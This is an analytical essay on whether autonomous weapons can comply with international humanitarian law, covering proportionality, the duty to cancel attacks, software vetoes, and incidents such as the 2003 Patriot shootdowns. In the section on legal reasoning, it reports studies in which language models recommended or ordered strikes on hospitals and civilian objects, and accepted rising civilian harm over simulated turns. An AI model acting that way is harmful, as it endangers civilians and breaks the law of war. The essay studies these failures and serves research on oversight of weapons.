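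Sari extends the argument to proportionality, which on this view applies only once the weapon has selected a target. The weapon could then send its sensor data to a person, but Sari expects this to slow the attack. It could assess proportionality itself, though Sari thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough for that. Or it could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which Sari expects would make it much less useful.

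However, attackers must refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack, so a commander cannot leave the whole proportionality assessment until the weapon has found a possible target. One way to assess proportionality beforehand is the worst-case rule, which compares the greatest expected harm with the least expected advantage.

### A duty to exercise discretion

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the conclusion that Sari avoids. According to Sari, they argue in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law of armed conflict requires discretion, which automated systems cannot exercise.

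The argument resembles a rule of administrative law. An official with the power to decide individual cases must consider each one, and may not settle them all in advance with a rigid rule. A commander who activates a weapon over a road settles cases in advance in the same way, by deciding to attack every matching vehicle before any of them arrives. A soldier ordered to stop trucks might notice children in the back of one and hold fire, but the weapon only applies its preset rule. Better sensors would not answer this objection, because a weapon that recognised trucks perfectly would still be applying a fixed rule.

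However, administrative law often allows officials to follow a general policy as long as they remain willing to consider an exceptional case. By analogy, a commander could set limits as a policy and keep the power to stop the weapon when something unusual happens. Exceptional cases are also very rare for some weapons. For example, a ship's crew does not need to consider the individual circumstances of each missile flying towards it.

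The duty of discretion is therefore a good reason to keep a person able to intervene, but a weak reason to treat every autonomous weapon as unlawful. States have not treated them all as unlawful either. The CCW drafts prohibited some and allowed others under conditions, which would make little sense if all were already illegal.

### How an autonomous weapon differs from a shell

Artillery shells and long-range missiles also strike after the last human decision. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a headquarters 800 kilometres away, and the staff may leave before it arrives. A loitering munition that searches for ten minutes allows less time for such changes. Finland told the September session that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

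Delay alone does not make a weapon unlawful, and the cruise missile involves a longer delay than the searching munition. The important difference is that the missile's commander has chosen a specific target. Before firing at the headquarters, that commander can find out who works there, who lives next door and what destroying it would achieve, although some of that information may be out of date when the missile arrives. The munition's commander has chosen only a category of target, and may never have had the same information about the vehicle it strikes.

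Sari contrasts two weapons that home in on radar, the Harpy and the American HARM missile. A crew can fire the HARM at a radar that someone has already selected, and its flight is short. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and attack radars that nobody knew were there. American policy draws a similar line by classing a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

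The line is not always clear. Gunners may shell a wood because they believe troops are hiding in it, without having seen any particular soldier. A missile fired at a moving ship may have to search when it arrives, and could find a different ship. The maker of the SPICE-250 said that whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement. The same weapon could therefore fall on either side of the line.

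Limits can also make an autonomous weapon very similar to an artillery shell. Suppose a commander is watching a lone tank in an empty field through a reconnaissance drone, and activates a munition over 300 metres of that field for three minutes. The munition is set to strike any tank, but in practice the commander has chosen this one. The comparison is fair here because someone has looked at the target. If the commander expands the search to twenty square kilometres that nobody has observed, the munition is no longer comparable to a shell fired at a known position.

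IHL allows artillery, even though nobody can recall a shell after firing it. This rebuts the claim that a person must always be able to intervene until impact, but it does not support launching a weapon at targets that nobody has found.

### What remains of the duty to cancel or suspend

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises only once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. A commander who receives no information from the weapon might argue that this never became apparent. The ICRC answers that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information during the attack, as far as feasible.

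Acting on that information also requires a way to stop the weapon. In the transcribed UN debate, Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander may take care but have no way to stop a drone, or may have an off switch and carelessly never use it. Pakistan wanted the rules to require people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement. The ICRC shared New Zealand's related concern that compliance should extend beyond the determination into action.

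A jammed link can cut off the video from the weapon, the orders to it, or both. Suppose a scout reports by radio that refugees are approaching, but the commander cannot reach the drone. The commander now knows that the attack may have become unlawful and must do whatever is still possible, such as warning the refugees or having someone shoot the drone down. If neither is possible, the outcome depends on how the drone behaves without a link.

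China told the session that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". Deactivating when the connection is lost protects the refugees, but it also lets the enemy defeat the weapon by jamming it, and resistance to jamming is a common reason for making a weapon autonomous. If the drone keeps searching, only its limits and its own sensors can prevent it from striking the refugees. A commander who expects jamming should therefore assess the possible strikes as if nobody will be able to intervene.

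The ICRC and the United States have both suggested that a weapon should deactivate when it no longer serves the military purpose it was launched for. That would stop a forgotten drone from searching for targets for weeks, but it would not help the refugees, because a drone looking for tanks still serves its purpose when civilians arrive. This kind of self-deactivation therefore cannot replace the ability to cancel an attack for legal reasons.

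A very fast weapon gives its crew no time to reconsider each shot. Finland suggested that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack after people have lost the ability to do so. The Harpy already does this in a simple way by breaking off when a radar goes silent. However, it responds only to the radar signal, so it would not break off because civilians were nearby.

**A supervisor with many weapons** may have a perfect link and enough time for each decision, but too many decisions to make. Suppose, using invented figures, that each weapon finds a match every ten minutes on average and strikes shortly afterwards unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor needs thirty seconds to examine a match and misses any others that occur in that time. If matches occur at random and *a* is the average number across all the weapons in thirty seconds, the supervisor misses a share of *a* /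 (1 + *a*).

| Weapons per supervisor | Average matches in 30 seconds | Share that nobody examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% |

With twenty weapons, half the strikes would go ahead without anyone checking them, even if the supervisor never rested. That share would be higher if a column of vehicles set off several weapons at once. An armed force could make the weapons wait for approval. A busy supervisor would then let targets escape rather than fail to notice civilians, but the weapons would no longer be autonomous.

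Human approval can also become a formality. The Lieber Institute reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people in Gaza as targets, often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks. But if operators under pressure hardly examined targets that needed their approval, they would probably not be more careful when a strike would go ahead without it.

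### When precautions rule out the autonomous option

The United States and the ICRC both accept that people are required to intervene only where this is feasible. The remaining dispute is about how thorough the assessment before activation must be, and whether a commander may choose a weapon that makes later intervention impossible.

The ICRC would often answer no to the second question, because it holds attackers to the precautions that another weapon would have made feasible, including a warning to civilians. Boothby reaches a similar result from the duty to verify targets, and thinks the attacker should send a manned mission if it could fulfil that duty and an autonomous one could not.

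Sari agrees that humans must take part where they can feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But Sari does not think humans must always take part, because their involvement may slow an attack until it has almost no military value, or impose a burden that manifestly outweighs the protection it offers. In such cases Sari would allow a machine to carry out all four components, if it can verify targets well enough and its military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. This goes further than the ICRC would accept.

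Whether using an autonomous weapon is lawful therefore depends in many cases on the alternatives. Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy fighting vehicles on a road near a village. If an operator could fly a drone with the same warhead and a reliable link, the autonomous munition would be hard to justify. The operator could easily check each vehicle and its surroundings, and could wait to strike until the vehicle had passed the village.

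If jamming makes that impossible and the only other weapon is a rocket barrage across the road, the autonomous munition might well harm fewer civilians. The duty to minimise incidental harm would then favour it over the barrage. But the commander could not lawfully use either weapon if both attacks would be indiscriminate or disproportionate.

The commander might also wait or send a patrol. New Zealand's military manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how much risk gathering more would pose to their own force. Waiting an hour may be feasible if the vehicles are moving between depots, but not if they are about to overrun a position. A commander who rejects the safer option needs a military reason of this kind, not the convenience of leaving the weapon unsupervised.

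An armed force could also make supervision infeasible itself, for example by buying only munitions without a data link. A commander can use only what is available, so the duty in Article 57 may not cover the earlier decision about what to buy. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, argues that states have a wider obligation to develop the means of gathering information, in proportion to their resources. If she is right, a wealthy state could not keep citing a shortage of data links and operators that it chose to create. A poorer state under heavy jamming would have a better excuse for using the autonomous munition, but it would still have to confine the munition to places where every strike the state could reasonably foresee would be lawful.

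## Could sensors and software in the weapon supply the missing judgement?

When jamming cuts the link to an autonomous weapon, its own sensors are the only source of new information about what it will hit. A commander cannot tell from the limits set before launch whether a truck is carrying families or whether a soldier in a trench has lost consciousness. If the weapon could detect such facts and hold fire, the commander would not have to foresee all of them. Researchers have proposed several designs that would do this, ranging from an ambitious one that encodes a large part of the law of war to a simple one that looks only for a few things, such as a red cross or a sign of surrender.

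### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, proposed building legal rules into armed robots. One component is the ethical governor, which takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that fires. A proposed strike has to pass four checks:

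1. Software turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". If it is not certain enough what the target is, the weapon holds fire.
2. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and others from the rules of engagement for that mission. A single match blocks the strike.
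3. The governor checks whether the mission's rules require the strike. If they do not, the weapon holds fire.
4. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm. If even that would do too much damage for a target of that importance, it blocks the strike.

The last check uses a table that grades military necessity from 1 to 5. The weapon may cause no collateral damage at grade 1, a low amount at grade 2, and a high amount only at grade 5. Arkin's team made up these values for a demonstration.

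The team tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the strike because its rules counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

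The drone had already identified its targets with confidence in both scenarios, so the simulation tested the rules, not the sensors. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in the confusion of battle was a major assumption. The demonstration also gave every small enemy group in the area the same necessity grade, 2 out of 5, which would not have let the governor distinguish the advancing vehicle in the clinic example from the one that had broken down.

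Encoding a rule in software can also change it. IHL protects cultural property from attack, but the governor's version blocked strikes on anything close to such property. That mistake made the rule more cautious, but an encoding error could just as easily permit too much.

### Weapons that only hold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought software that reasons about everything the law permits would be prone to error. They proposed a "minimally just" weapon with a short, fixed list of things it must not hit: protected symbols and places, signs of surrender, and people who are hors de combat. A person still chooses the target. If the weapon detects something on the list that the person did not expect, it aborts the strike.

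The word "expect" helps deal with enemy deception. If the strike's planners already know that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store, the emblem need not stop the weapon. Galliott and Scholz add that armed forces could check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross.

This design needs far less interpretation than the ethical governor, and the weapon never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. However, the list does not specifically include ordinary civilians, who wear no emblem and have no reason to signal surrender. The design also assumes that a person has already chosen and checked the target. On a weapon that searches for its own targets, the list would have to make up for the missing check.

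An abort rule based on civilian presence would cover more people. The weapon would abort its attack whenever it detected anyone near the target who might be a civilian, again without weighing harm against advantage. Sari points out that avoiding all risk to civilian objects is harder than avoiding all risk to civilians. A weapon that aborted near any house or power line would seldom strike anything outside open country. The rule would also leave surrendered soldiers unprotected unless the weapon held fire near every person.

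### What a veto adds to the limits

All these designs can work as a veto on top of limits on area, time and target type. The veto only blocks strikes that the limits would otherwise allow, so adding it cannot make a new kind of unlawful strike possible. Even a poor detector will prevent some unlawful strikes, but it will sometimes prevent lawful ones too.

A veto does not protect people the software fails to recognise. It may also fail at the same time as the weapon misidentifies a target, because the veto and the targeting often depend on the same camera. For example, smoke can make a tractor look like a tank and also hide the farmer driving it.

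The benefit lasts only if commanders keep using the weapon in the same places. Suppose a veto stops 80% of unlawful strikes. If commanders trust the veto enough to send the weapon where chances for unlawful strikes are five times as common, the number of unlawful strikes returns to its original level. If they send it where such chances are even more common, civilians are worse off than they were without the veto.

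How much protection a veto gives also depends on what share of the people the weapon encounters are hors de combat. In an invented example, the software recognises 80% of people who are hors de combat and wrongly spares 10% of those who are not. At the start of an attack on a trench, 50 of every 1,000 people who match the target profile are hors de combat. The weapon would strike 10 of them and 855 lawful targets, so about 1% of its strikes would be unlawful. After several waves, half of those left may be wounded or trying to surrender. For every 1,000 matches, the same software would then strike 100 protected people and 450 lawful targets, so about 18% of its strikes would be unlawful.

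### Can the weapon perceive the facts?

Software can replace a person's judgement only if it can perceive the relevant facts, it can apply the legal categories to them, and the law allows it to do so. It could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Emblems are probably the easiest thing to detect. As an illustration, *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, but it gives no error rate.

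An enemy could try to defeat such a detector. Researchers altered stop signs with marks that looked like ordinary wear, and a neural network misclassified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Someone could alter a red cross in the same way. Galliott and Scholz report that another team's detector recognised all the altered signs, and that the first test had used neatly cropped pictures. They concluded that a trick that works at every distance, angle and light level is hard to imagine, but that the question needed more research.

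Detecting people and vehicles from the air is a more general task. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, study the object detector YOLOv11 on drone images that include thermal and night-time pictures. Such work matters for an abort rule, which cannot work at night unless the weapon can detect people in the dark. But a high detection score would not show that a weapon can tell civilians from fighters, since a thermal image reveals little about who a person is.

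*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested whether three general-purpose AI models that can interpret images could tell civilian drones from attacking ones in a simulated game. Every model got the civilian category wrong at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified a white quadcopter as harmless and sent two defenders to capture it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same drone as hostile because of its design and propeller guards. GPT-5 Nano ordered the nearest defender to destroy it and gave only the distance as its reason. These were small, fast models and the published replies are selected examples, so they show how such errors arise but not how often the best current models make them.

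*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) uses a similar game with a harder task. Birds and civilian drones fly towards the defended area much as intruders do, so the defenders need pictures as well as movement to tell them apart. In a second version, the intruders are disguised as birds. A test of whether weapons can recognise protected people would need the same kind of deception, because some soldiers will pretend to surrender.

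There appears to be no public test of how often software recognises surrender in drone footage. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that weapons use ordinary and infrared cameras to identify people who are surrendering, wounded or unarmed. This would move the burden of recognition from the people in danger to the attacker, but the paper does not show that it works.

Such a test would have to be large. If software recognised every one of 300 independent surrenders, statisticians could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. That result would not cover real combat if the test used volunteers who raise their hands on a training ground, because they do not behave like exhausted soldiers crawling out of a ruined dugout. The ICRC also warns that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because of enemy deception,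 hacking and unforeseen interactions with other systems.

### Can software apply the law to the facts?

Researchers can test a language model's legal reasoning separately from perception by giving it the facts in words. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names and places disguised. The scenarios involved problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military objectives next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, which three language models then used to judge whether each recommended action complied with IHL.

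| Type of model | Share of recommendations that complied |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 85–92% |
| Large models with downloadable weights | 76–82% |
| Small models running on a laptop | 31–39% |
| The same small models, heavily compressed | 7.5–14.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The models usually erred by failing to identify a rule that applied, and seldom broke a rule they had identified. The leading models erred mostly in difficult cases, such as close questions of proportionality. The small models frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average.

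A drone whose communications are jammed could not use the large models, because they ran in data centres. The small models ran on a laptop but took about half a minute to answer. Compression made them faster, but they still met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Li and colleagues tested the models in January and February 2026, and newer ones of every size probably do better.

The exact scores are less certain than the ranking. In a check on 27 scenarios, the best AI judges disagreed with human experts about 7% of the time, which is close to the best model's 8% violation rate. The three judges were also among the models under test. The main results include no score for human officers, so they cannot show whether a commander would score higher or lower than 92%.

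Missing or contradictory information made the models' decisions worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its decisions when it had the full scenario, 0.74 when the testers removed 40% of the text, and 0.52 when they removed 60%. It scored 0.48 when 40% of the information contradicted the rest. These figures measure tactics, including the choice of targets, and not compliance with IHL. Instead of asking for more information, the models tended to fall back on simple comparisons, such as troop numbers, or to pick one of two conflicting reports and ignore the other. This is more worrying than the lower scores, because a weapon that must hold fire when in doubt needs to do the opposite.

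*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), an earlier study, suggests that performance can also change during a conflict. In its 90 crisis simulations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose actions over many turns. All three ordered strikes on civilian objects, with LLaMA averaging 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 0.90. On the study's casualty scale, the average civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These models are now old, and Drinkall did not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. But testing a model only once on each question would not reveal this kind of change.

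Both studies examined software that recommends actions to a commander. Neither required the software to determine for itself who was in a building. A weapon that used the same model would have to do this, so it would make errors of perception as well as these errors of legal reasoning.

### May software make the legal assessment?

The ICRC says that decisions about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply IHL only through human decisions. It also holds that terms such as "military objective" involve values that no formula can fully capture. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful.

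Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical from the legal in this way. A weapon that gathers sensor data and compares it with a target profile to a set level of confidence already does part of what the duty to verify targets requires. The rule on doubt also does not specify who must apply it. Software that holds fire when its confidence is too low treats the object as civilian, which is the result the law requires. For Sari, the issue is whether a reasonable commander would accept the set confidence level.

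This reply works best when the doubt is about what an object is, rather than who is inside it. Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, also argues that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" in the Protocol clearly refer to human thinking, so a state could require a person to perform or directly control those tasks.

Jensen (2020) goes further than Sari. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen thinks the debate about human control distracts from the most important question, whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. Jensen expects that machines may one day carry out the analysis in Article 57 at least as well as people do.

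Governments have not settled the dispute. A June 2026 draft of the CCW text called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean a person must carry out the assessment, or only that a person must be responsible for it.

The disagreement matters less if software only backs up a commander's judgement. Suppose a commander has judged every foreseeable strike in an area to be lawful and adds a detector for medical emblems in case an ambulance takes a wrong turn. The detector is then an extra precaution, and the commander has not delegated any decision that the ICRC reserves for people.

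The detector's error rate matters much more if the commander knows that ambulances use the road and relies on the detector to spare them. The ICRC's test covers strikes that the user can reasonably foresee, so a nearly perfect detector might make a strike on an ambulance too unlikely to count. If the detector misses one ambulance in ten, such strikes remain foreseeable and the commander should not activate the weapon there. So even on the ICRC's view, the error rate affects where a commander may use the weapon. How well an emblem detector works is also a fairly simple question about equipment, whereas software that decides whether two civilian deaths are excessive would replace the commander's judgement about proportionality.

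### Would better-than-human accuracy be enough?

Arkin told *The New York Times* in 2008 that intelligent robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently do. If they did, insisting on human judgement might lead to more deaths.

Supporters of this view want to settle the question with evidence about particular weapons. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that philosophical reasoning alone cannot prove that every possible autonomous weapon would break the law, because there are too many designs and settings. This is a good answer to people who consider all such weapons unlawful, but it does not help a commander decide whether a particular weapon is good enough to use in a particular village.

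"Better than humans" is also unclear until someone specifies which humans. Suppose 5% of an autonomous weapon's strikes on a trench hit people who are hors de combat, compared with 8% for artillery crews who cannot see the trench and 2% for drone operators with a video link. The autonomous weapon is better than the artillery crews, but an attacker who could feasibly use the drone operators should still do so. If jamming grounds their drones, the relevant comparison is with the artillery crews.

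People and software can also work together. If an operator misses 10% of surrenders, the software misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together would miss only 2%. Their mistakes will not be completely unrelated when both use the same blurred image. Even so, a weapon that outperforms a person working alone may do worse than a person and software working together.

A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences in performance, because a weapon may recognise tanks in a desert very well but wounded soldiers in a wood very badly. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, but the criticism applies equally to supporters who quote a single accuracy figure.

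Different evidence is therefore relevant to each of the three questions:

| Question | Most useful error rate | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon perceive the fact? | Share of protected people and objects it misses, by weather, terrain and type of deception | Operators who see the same images for the same time, and troops on the spot where an attacker could feasibly use them |
| Can it apply the legal category? | Share of cases with known facts in which its answer is one that no reasonable commander would give | Commanders and military lawyers who judge the same cases separately, including how often they disagree |
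| May it do so in law? | Unlawful strikes by the weapon alone, by people alone and by both together | The best method that is feasible in that attack |

The last row could settle the question for Sari, who accepts that software may sometimes verify a target by itself, but not for the ICRC, which holds that people must make the legal decision however well a machine performs.

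## What has happened when bounded autonomous weapons were used?

Error rates from combat would help a commander choose between an autonomous weapon and the alternatives. The ideal source would be a log of every activation, recording the limits set, what the weapon struck and what was actually there, but no armed force appears to publish one. The public evidence is mainly accident inquiries, press reports and claims by manufacturers and armies, so it covers obvious failures and publicized successes much better than ordinary use.

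According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, many stay in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Because these conditions usually occur together, experience provides little evidence of what limits on area, time and target type would achieve alone.

### Guns that defend ships and vehicles

The Phalanx ship-defence gun operates under favourable conditions. It fires at fast objects approaching the ship, it has a short range, and the crew decides when to switch it to automatic. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. Public accounts do not make clear whether a sailor approved the burst or the gun fired by itself.

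Two earlier accidents show that these weapons can hit the wrong thing even at sea. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. According to the Pentagon, the gun fixed on the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri two to three miles away. In June 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer, the Yūgiri, shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

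The target profile failed in both cases, and no civilians were harmed only because none were nearby. The first accident also shows that a gun can damage a larger area than the one it searches for targets, since rounds that miss keep flying.

Ships sometimes operate near civilian traffic. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recalls that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. People made the decision to fire, but the ship carried the Aegis combat system, which *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) lists among weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. If Aegis had been in an automatic mode, it would have been operating under the same busy air route.

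Israel has used an active protection system called Trophy on its tanks in and around Gaza since 2011. It can operate in a town because it reacts only to incoming fire close to the tank and the crew can switch it off. Published accounts mostly describe the rockets and missiles that Trophy has stopped and seldom mention who was standing near the tank, so they cannot show how often an interception injures bystanders.

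### Weapons that home in on radar

The Harpy has the advantage of a distinctive target, enemy air-defence radar, but its combat record is hard to establish. In May 2025 India said it had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan. Pakistan said the drones were Harops, a related model that an operator can steer by camera, and that one civilian had died. It is unclear from these statements which strikes, if any, a drone made by homing in on a radar signal without an operator, so they provide little evidence about how well the limits worked.

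During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired on an American air-defence battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army. The pilot had chosen the target, so this was not an autonomous search, but the incident shows that detecting a working radar is not enough to establish whose it is. A library of enemy signals would solve that problem only where the two sides use different radars.

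### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The F-16 attacked a battery of Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft in the same campaign and killed three airmen. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and advised the Army after the accidents.

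According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like its own. Both permitted target types were unmanned and military by nature.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen instantly. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. Patriot classifies the objects it tracks by their speed, trajectory, altitude and reply to an electronic identification signal, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The Tornado met all the criteria for a missile, and it did not reply to the signal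 because its equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). One was the target profile, which was "very broad" because its programmers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have based it on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

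The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew supervised the weapon throughout, but they also lacked information they needed to correct it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They did not have the codes for a second identification signal that all the coalition aircraft used. The board uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters.

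The American investigation put more weight on the Tornado's faulty equipment. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but found the rules not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

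After this accident, commanders tried to add a second check. According to Hawley, batteries kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

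The official account differs from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered two launches. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. Because the accounts conflict, it is uncertain whether anyone intended to fire. If Hawley is right, the extra check failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what mode the batteries were in.

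Central Command also found that each new report made the operators more confident that they were seeing the same hostile missile. Three groups had looked at the track, and all made the same mistake. Adding supervisors helps much less when they all depend on similar radars than when one of them has a different source of information, such as the flight plans of friendly aircraft.

The campaign provides a real example of the base-rate effect. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, all successfully or probably so, and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot also wrongly shot down two allied aircraft, or about one per 20,500 flights. Those two shootdowns still made up 18% of its eleven engagements, because there were so few real targets.

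One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few other objects there that Safeguard could mistake for a warhead, and missing a warhead would have been a catastrophe. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode, which was then operating at lower altitudes than Safeguard was built for, among thousands of friendly aircraft.

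The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. The U.S. Army said it had changed hardware, software and tactics, and had added satellite radio to improve the flow of information. The inquiries covered allied military aircraft, so they do not measure the danger to civilian aircraft. But a profile based on a flight path and a missing reply could also match a civilian aircraft with faulty equipment.

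### Anti-vehicle mines

Anti-vehicle mines have the smallest possible operating area, since each lies in one spot. But many have no time limit, and nobody supervises them once the soldiers who laid them have left. The ICRC says armed forces have used mines much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

*Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by the campaign against landmines, counted 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2024. Civilians made up about 90% of those whose status was known. The total includes casualties from anti-personnel mines and unexploded shells, so it does not show how many people anti-vehicle mines harmed. It still illustrates the harm weapons do when they stay active after the fighting has moved on and most of the people who can set them off are civilians.

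### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with an explosive charge, became famous in 2021 as possibly the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. The claim comes from a report completed that March by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The report describes fighting in 2020, when forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back those of Khalifa Haftar.

The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

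These statements do not show that a Kargu-2 chose and struck anyone by itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator steering the drone. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do. The panel did not identify an autonomous strike or attribute a death to one. STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

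The account also gives no operating area, time window or target profile. Without these, an investigator could not tell whether a strike had stayed within its limits. An investigator also could not tell from the account whether any of the retreating fighters were hors de combat. The case is evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield by 2020, but it does not show how well limits worked there.

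### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Jamming has led both Ukraine and Russia to put more software on their drones. Commonly, a pilot picks out a vehicle on the drone's video and locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the link, the software steers the drone the rest of the way. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because the pilot selected the target.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would be a large military benefit, but the legality of each strike still depends on whether the pilot chose the target properly.

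The line becomes less clear if the drone loses sight of the vehicle. Suppose a pilot locks on to a tank, the link fails, and the tank drives behind some trees. A drone that looks for the same tank near its last position for a few seconds is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it will accept any tank it finds nearby, it may strike one that the pilot never saw, such as a wreck that villagers are stripping for metal. Makers could advertise both drones as able to "re-acquire" a target, despite this crucial legal difference. The difference depends on how far and how long the drone may search and how closely the new object must resemble the old one, but public accounts rarely include these settings.

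In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries. It said that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and detonated when they reached designated targets. People had chosen the airfields and the aircraft in advance, which left few decisions to the software. The setting was also favourable because parked bombers are distinctive, military by nature and separated from civilian traffic. The attack is good evidence that software can complete an attack that people have planned in detail, but only weak evidence about how a drone would perform if it were sent to search a road for targets.

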